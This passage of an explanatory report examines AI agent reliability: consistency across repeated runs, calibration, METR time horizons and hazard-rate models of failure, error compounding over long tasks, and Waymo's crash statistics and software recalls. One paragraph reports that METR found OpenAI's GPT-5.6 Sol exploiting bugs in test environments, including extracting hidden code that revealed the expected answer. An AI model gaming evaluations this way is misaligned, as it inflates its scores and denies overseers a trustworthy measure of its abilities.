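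The agents differed more clearly under rephrasing, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Rephrasing hurt them more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the same one even after a slight misreading, whereas an agent searching the web may do something entirely different.

### How much reliability comes with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues say they designed their measures so that gains in accuracy would not automatically produce gains in reliability. The tracker's table gives reason to doubt that this worked, because the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability across the 15 agents is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. These five agents cover the range.

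| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Most of the correlation comes from predictability, which counts for a third of the overall score and is measured only by the Brier score. Predictability has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

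The Brier score would rise with accuracy even if agents learned nothing about their own limits. An agent that always says it is 90% confident would score 0.32 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.83 at 80% accuracy, although its confidence would be equally uninformative in both cases. Much of the apparent progress in predictability may therefore just be accuracy rising toward the level that overconfident agents already claimed.

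The three most accurate agents, all at 79% or 80%, had Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. Each would have done better, scoring about 0.83 or 0.84, by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. The most accurate agent also tied for the worst discrimination, at 0.54. This result supports Rabanser and colleagues' view better than the overall score does, because a highly accurate agent gave almost no warning of its failures.

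Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, with both high and very low accuracy pushing it towards 1. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 largely because it fails the same tasks every time. This effect may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest instead that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

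A fairer comparison would separate luck from difficulty. If the average accuracy is a, the results of all runs have a variance of a(1 − a). Some of it arises because certain tasks are harder than others, and the rest is luck between runs of the same task. If C is the outcome consistency, luck's share of the variance is

(1 − C) / (4a(1 − a))

For the two filing agents, this gives 0% for Agent A, which always misfiled handwritten forms, and 100% for Agent B, which failed at random. These results would be the same at any other accuracy. In the tracker's data, luck accounts for between 20% and 29% of the variance for the four most accurate agents and between 27% and 45% for the others. These figures understate luck's share by about a fifth because each task was run only five times. The most accurate agents therefore fail somewhat more systematically than the others, which gives the optimists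 some support, but luck still plays a substantial part.

Whether progress in reliability counts as small also depends on the scale. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the error rate falls from 83% to 20%, a drop of about three quarters. Overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.85, which cuts its distance from a perfect score by about half. Reliability improved more slowly partly because robustness was already above 0.9 for most agents and had little room to grow. Rabanser and colleagues note that if the trend in their first results continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability within three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

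### Would perfect accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that was always right would also be reliable. They compare this to fairness, since a classifier that never errs can't err more often for one group of people than for another. But they consider the point irrelevant in practice, because today's models are far from perfect and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

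The part about harder tests is weak. An office that files documents cares about accuracy on its own documents, which don't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. If an agent reached 99.999% on them, its rating on GAIA would hardly matter. The argument is stronger if people give more capable agents harder jobs, as they have so far.

Their stronger answer is that an agent can score 100% on a benchmark and still lack robustness, failing when a customer words a request differently or a supplier changes its date format. Developers can find such weaknesses only by testing the agent under changed conditions.

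### Corrections and admitted limits

The first version of the study miscalculated outcome consistency. It divided the variance of the five runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but calculated the two variances in slightly different ways. Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio was 1.25, so the score, which was 1 minus the ratio, was negative and counted as 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs got the same 0 as one that succeeded in three. The measure was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

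Four outsiders spotted the error, and the published version uses (2p − 1)², which gives 0.36 for four successes out of five. The correction makes agents look more consistent, but Princeton University reports that the general trend is unchanged. With only five runs, the corrected scores are still slightly too high, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The researchers also closed loopholes that let agents find the answers to GAIA's questions.

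Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each with a single set of supporting software, which could have affected the results. They also point out that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, where developers often choose a higher setting for accuracy.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on new papers, objects to the equal weights in the overall score. In finance, for instance, breaking a rule is far more serious than an unpredictable computing bill. The reviewer also suspects that some measures overlap and are counted twice, and doubts the agents' own confidence ratings and the AI model used to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues concede that the judge may be unreliable. They defend the confidence ratings as the only practical method for ordinary customers, who can't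 see inside the models.

### What other groups measured in 2026

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated customer worded its replies differently from run to run, so their results partly reflect sensitivity to rephrasing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on each of 87 tasks. The last column of the table below shows the share of tasks on which each agent would succeed in every run if all tasks were equally hard for it.

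| Agent | Runs per task | Average success | Success on every run | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.01% |
| Sonnet | 5 | 19.3% | 13.8% | 0.03% |

For all four agents, the share of tasks solved on every run was much lower than the average success rate, as Rabanser and colleagues would expect. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them on all five runs, so someone who saw it pass once could not assume it would pass again.

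But agents also differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. Claude Opus 5's rate of passing all 20 runs was 71% of its average success rate, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3. Their average success rates differ by only nine points, so a customer comparing the averages would badly underestimate the difference in reliability. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on passing all 20 runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* likewise found that, on the same 50 tasks, results varied between runs for 18% of tasks with one OpenAI model and 46% with Sonnet. These results support separate measurement more directly than the Princeton trend does, because they show that accuracy can rank agents in the wrong order for work that has to succeed every time.

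Coding agents show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many models' scores were two to three times as high when they had to pass at least one of three attempts as when they had to pass all three.

Repeating a test can also reveal agents that fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task and recorded whether they made the right decisions. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred across attempts.

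Newer evidence conflicts with the almost perfect scores that Rabanser and colleagues reported for handling faults. Li and colleagues classified about 80% of failures as problems with using tools. Agents didn't recover from an error message, an unmet condition or a failed search, and sometimes carried on as though the action had worked. The agents probably caused many of these errors themselves. Such errors may be harder to recover from than random outages because repeating the same request won't help.

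### Building reliability on purpose

Besides new measurements, Rabanser and colleagues want developers to train agents to be consistent and to recognise likely failures, and companies to set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves a test environment. One of their more speculative ideas is an agent that tries many strategies during development but follows one fixed plan once deployed.

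They see the progress in calibration and safety as a sign that developers have deliberately trained for both, and the lack of progress in consistency and discrimination as a sign that developers haven't trained for those. This is plausible, but companies keep their training methods secret, and better calibration could also be a by-product of higher accuracy. Li and colleagues' own training experiment doesn't separate the two explanations either. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks outside their test, rewarding each successful attempt, and its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

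A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same computing power. One copy would earn a reward for each successful attempt, and the other only when several attempts at the same task all succeeded. If the copies reached similar accuracy but the second had a much higher pass^20, developers could build consistency separately from capability. If the two copies improved equally on both measures, rewarding each success would be enough.

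Companies that use agents can set requirements before the answer is known. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the Princeton measures but rejects a combined score. Firms would instead set a minimum for each measure before testing begins. An agent that handled rephrased requests perfectly but broke the rules on payments too often would then fail, whatever its average score.

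## Do small errors add up over long tasks?

An agent can fail at any step of a long task, so even a small failure rate per step can greatly reduce its chance of completing the task. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody corrects errors. The task then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
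| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task the agent can manage, n = ln s / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this kind of compounding to argue that tests of short tasks can understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a single-step test, but it lengthens the task an agent can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693. By the same formula, an agent that must finish 1,000-step tasks 99% of the time can fail on only about one step in 100,000.

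### How METR measures the length of a task

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

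success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, but agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a string of separate tasks as one long task, so it would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

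Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

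Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports three estimates of the model's 50% horizon, none of which METR endorsed: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

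The growth trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating human completion times differently changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

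### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

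success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains how its horizon can be one day rather than two.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate s is h × ln s / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 5 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 14 minutes 99% of the time.

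The constant-hazard model fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The second is about a quarter of the first, while constant hazard predicts about a third, but the difference was within the margin of error. Ord drew constant-hazard curves for six agents and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, with one adjustable number instead of two.

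People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing failed parts of a task. He also noted that the data combined people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern.

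### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Ord has since changed his mind and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. The newer view uses a Weibull curve, e^(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites estimates of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

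A falling hazard helps on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, but it makes shorter tasks riskier than the constant-hazard model predicts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the curves give these results:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |
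| METR's curve, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes |

Researchers can't yet tell from the data which of these curves is more accurate. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry fitted many curves to the results and tested each on task families he had left out of the fitting. The Weibull curve and most versions of METR's own curve predicted the results on those tasks about equally well.

The choice between METR's curve and a constant hazard matters most at high success rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Its extrapolated 99% horizon is roughly 15 to 20 seconds with METR's curve and 10 minutes with a constant hazard.

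Occasional failures on easy tasks cause much of this uncertainty. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours, but reduced its 50% horizon to nine hours, because the curve no longer had to fall so gradually. He also tried a version in which no agent could exceed 99.5%, even on the shortest tasks. If such a ceiling exists, an agent has no 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon is.

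### Different tasks can imitate a falling hazard

The apparent fall in the hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and 50% in each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks. A constant 30% hourly hazard on every task would predict 6% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent completes 22% of them, almost all easy ones. Its hazard therefore seems to fall over time, although it is constant within each task.

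Zhao proves that curves like METR's, with β at or below 1, can always arise in this way, even if the hazard rises within every task. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because METR uses different tasks for different lengths.

Running the same task twice helps test whether the hazard is constant within a task. If it is, two separate one-hour attempts carry the same total risk as one two-hour task that is equally hard per hour. The chance that both attempts succeed should then match the agent's success rate on tasks twice as long, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard falls within a task, two fresh starts are riskier than one long run, so the chance that both succeed should match the success rate on tasks more than twice as long.

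Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the match came at clearly less than twice the length, which suggests that the hazard rises. The newer data show the same result, but it disappears when the analysis uses only tasks that people completed while being timed.

The test needs strong assumptions, including that longer tasks are no harder per minute than shorter ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

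METR's results for GPT-5 also show how much tasks differ. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding at every task, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Many of its failures on long tasks therefore came from something in the task that it couldn't do, rather than from chance errors adding up.

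### Agents can repair their mistakes

The formula pⁿ also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but often it doesn't. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may see a test fail, then find and fix the line, and the finished program will be as good as if the line had been right the first time.

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, its chance of finishing a 1,000-step task is 0.004%. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task, and the chance rises to 37%. If it repairs 99%, the chance is 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and still repaired 90% of them.

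The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to success. The coding agent that took 217 steps in the disguised version of Django still made the right repair. If each step had carried a 1% risk of an error that was never corrected, the agent would have had about an 11% chance of getting that far. One case proves little, but many of the extra steps in such work are searches and checks that do no damage if they go wrong. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks.

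To fix a mistake, an agent needs a sign that something has gone wrong and a way to undo it. It has both more often in coding than in most other work, because it can run the program and restore an earlier version. A wrong figure copied into a report produces no error message, and an agent can't unsend an email. Even a clear error message may not be enough, as Li and colleagues found with their business agents.

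### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

A language model chooses each step based on what has happened so far, including its own earlier output. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in that history cause more mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn they named words from the list, and the models had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The models already had the plan and all the facts they needed, so the experiment measured only whether they could keep carrying out the plan.

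Sinha and colleagues found that models that were nearly perfect on the first turn became less accurate in later turns, though larger models stayed accurate for longer. They then varied the number of wrong answers in the history. With more errors in the history, a model was more likely to get the next turn wrong, and using a larger model didn't solve the problem. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

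Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this problem. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. Repeated addition is much simpler than most office work, so these results are weak evidence of how many steps of a real task an agent would complete. But the results with altered histories are strong evidence that earlier errors can themselves cause later ones, which a comparison of short and long tasks could not show.

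Self-conditioning doesn't affect the success rate if the first mistake ruins the task anyway. If agents can recover, it lowers the success rate because they make more mistakes even after a repair. For the agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its mistakes, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps drops from 37% to about 6% if its error rate triples after the first mistake, repaired or not. Starting again with a clean history, or removing a repaired mistake from the record, might reverse much of that drop.

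### Do longer tasks fail more randomly?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examined whether AI models fail consistently or at random. The researchers ran models repeatedly and split the errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. In the filing office, Agent A's repeated mistakes were bias and Agent B's random ones were mostly variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

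Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model they measured. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others, so they think scale alone is unlikely to eliminate this incoherence.

This doesn't prove that length causes the randomness. Models may reason for longer when they are unsure, and being unsure could also make their answers vary. The result is compatible with GPT-5's many consistent failures on METR's tasks, because the random share can grow with length while many failures still recur every time.

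A majority vote can correct many random failures, as it could for Agent B, but voting gets expensive when each attempt takes hours.

### The same progress at 50% and at 99%

Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that the graph doesn't measure reliability, but a longer horizon would still bring some. With a constant hazard, success rates would change as follows:

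| 50% horizon | 10-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 4 hours | 97.2% | 84% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 99.3% | 96% | 71% |
| 64 hours | 99.8% | 98.9% | 92% |

On tasks much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate roughly halves each time the horizon doubles, which is fast progress for anyone whose tasks stay the same length. But if people hand over tasks twice as long whenever the horizon doubles, the share of tasks that fail doesn't change, even if agents keep improving for years at the rate METR reports.

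The same model also implies that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is about three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, and a year and a half if they double every 89 days. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds a little over three doublings. The delay would be longer if the hazard decreases over the course of a task, at about ten doublings for k = 0.6.

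Figures from inside AI companies suggest that, in real work, there is a wide gap between succeeding half the time and succeeding more reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, from March to October 2026, agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts, because under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length would square the success rate and cut 46% to 21%, not 35%. The kind of work mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models.

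Naam estimates much shorter horizons at 80% success: about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes for Google's. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks roughly a tenth as long as those they complete about half the time, whereas Ord's original model predicts a third. These tasks weren't chosen to be equally hard at every length, so we can't tell from the figures whether errors accumulate within a task. Even so, someone who wants to delegate work without checking it can't safely rely on the one-third rule.

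METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. To test this, researchers could run successive generations of agents on a large, fixed set of tasks lasting 1, 5, 15 and 60 minutes, after checking by hand that each task is possible and its scoring works. If the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon, agents are becoming dependable on short tasks at the pace optimists expect. If the failure rate on one-minute tasks levels off at, say, one in 200 while the 50% horizon keeps growing, longer horizons won't be enough to make agents dependable.

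Testing whether errors accumulate requires a different experiment, which Zhao outlines. Researchers would take one long task and have agents attempt only the first part, then the first two parts, and so on, with many runs at each length. In some runs, they would plant a mistake early. The success rates at each length would show whether the hazard rises or falls within that task, and the runs with planted mistakes would show how often agents repair an error and how often it leads to another.

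## Do fixes made after deployment last?

An agent that notices its own mistake can repair it before the task ends. Developers have to fix the mistakes it misses, in a system that people are already using. Optimists expect these fixes to last and to outnumber the faults that updates introduce. The best public test of this is Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver in several US cities. Waymo has to report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so outsiders can see both how far the cars drive and many of the ways they fail.

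### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals below are calculated from the differences and percentages on the page.

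| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo, total | Humans, same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | about 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |

The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways, and Waymo's researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for these. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag figures are not adjusted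 this way and show the same 82% reduction as the adjusted injury figures.

Waymo evaluates the safety of its own cars, but anyone can download the data. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

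The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars, so beating it is easier than beating an attentive person in a new car. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo's page cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

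Waymo says its cars haven't yet driven enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. They have had only about three serious crashes, so even if chance is the only source of error, the true reduction in such crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The page combines all software releases, so good results from many of them could obscure a bad release. This is its main weakness as evidence of whether fixes last. The figures also count only crashes, so they leave out traffic violations that don't involve a crash.

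The page allows a rough check on the trend. One statistical example uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those from the current total leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark was almost the same in both cases, at 1.65 and 1.61. Unless Waymo changed how it counts, its crash rate has roughly halved, as the optimists would predict. Waymo (2026) also pointed out in a June update that its record had held up while it added airports and other complex areas.

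The improvement over human drivers is uneven. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. In some of the front-to-rear crashes, another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo, which better software can only partly prevent.

### A school-bus fault that came with an update

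Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. It owns all of them, so it carried out the recall by sending them new software. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do next. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the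 bus's lights were still flashing.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known school bus case came on 22 September. In October, engineers found out why cars were passing school buses more often. They sent a fix to the fleet starting on 5 November and reached every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

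According to Waymo, the behaviour "only manifested" with the August release. The 12 citations fit this, as they all date from between 25 September and 14 November. The fault was therefore a regression, and it would have been hard to foresee because the feature that made the cars drive on had been there before without causing it.

The release doesn't explain every incident. *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (FOX 7 Austin) reports that the Austin school district filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, at least seven more than Waymo links to the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Some of those may predate the release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident shown on television,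 which was that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible. Failing to detect the signals is a different problem from stopping for them and then driving off.

### After the school-bus fix

The Austin district said five incidents occurred in November after Waymo told it about the software changes. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but Waymo had updated every car by the time of the 1 December violation described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, up from 19 in mid-November. Waymo had meanwhile worked with the district to collect data on different bus light patterns, and it told reporters it had seen "material improvement",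 according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

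The November fix could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this, because it removed only one cause. A parent sees the same failure each time, a car passing a stopped school bus, but the engineers had at least two causes to fix, and probably three if the Atlanta car really couldn't detect the lights.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school-bus incidents it had identified took place after the fix, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus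 safety violations*.

Judging whether the fix worked requires knowing how far the cars drove before and after it. Suppose all the counted incidents happened between mid-September 2025 and the end of March 2026. The fleet was driving two million miles a week in October and more than four million by June, so it would have driven about 18 million miles in the nine weeks before Waymo finished the fix, and between 38 and 76 million in the 19 weeks after. If the two periods had equal numbers of incidents, the rate per mile would have fallen to between a half and a quarter of what it was. That would be worthwhile, but much less than one would hope for from a fix for a known fault. If a large majority of the incidents came after the fix, the rate may not have fallen at all.

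Waymo's reply is hard to interpret too. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation, and Waymo's first known case of the fault didn't lead to one. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March. Still, several months of school without a violation, with more cars on the road than a year earlier, would be good evidence that the later improvements worked. NHTSA's query should show whether there were violations that nobody cited.

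### Blackouts, floods and closed freeways

Waymo cars also failed in conditions they had rarely or never met before. When a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights in December 2025, the cars stalled at the dark lights and blocked streets. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

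Waymo explained the failure in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The procedure works well for one broken traffic light but failed when thousands broke at once, a risk that the expected number of failures doesn't measure.

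The next recall concerned floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with systems dating back to March 2022, which suggests that the fault had existed for years and did not come from a recent update.

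Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from places and weather where they might encounter a flooded high-speed road. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't make the cars less likely to fail once they were on a flooded road. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still working on a final remedy.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Freeways were fairly new to the service, which had expanded its freeway driving in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes six cases of cars driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day.

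Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put other precautions in place. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars entered freeway construction zones in the Bay Area, as Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and started work on new software. The first response therefore failed to prevent a similar problem within about a month.

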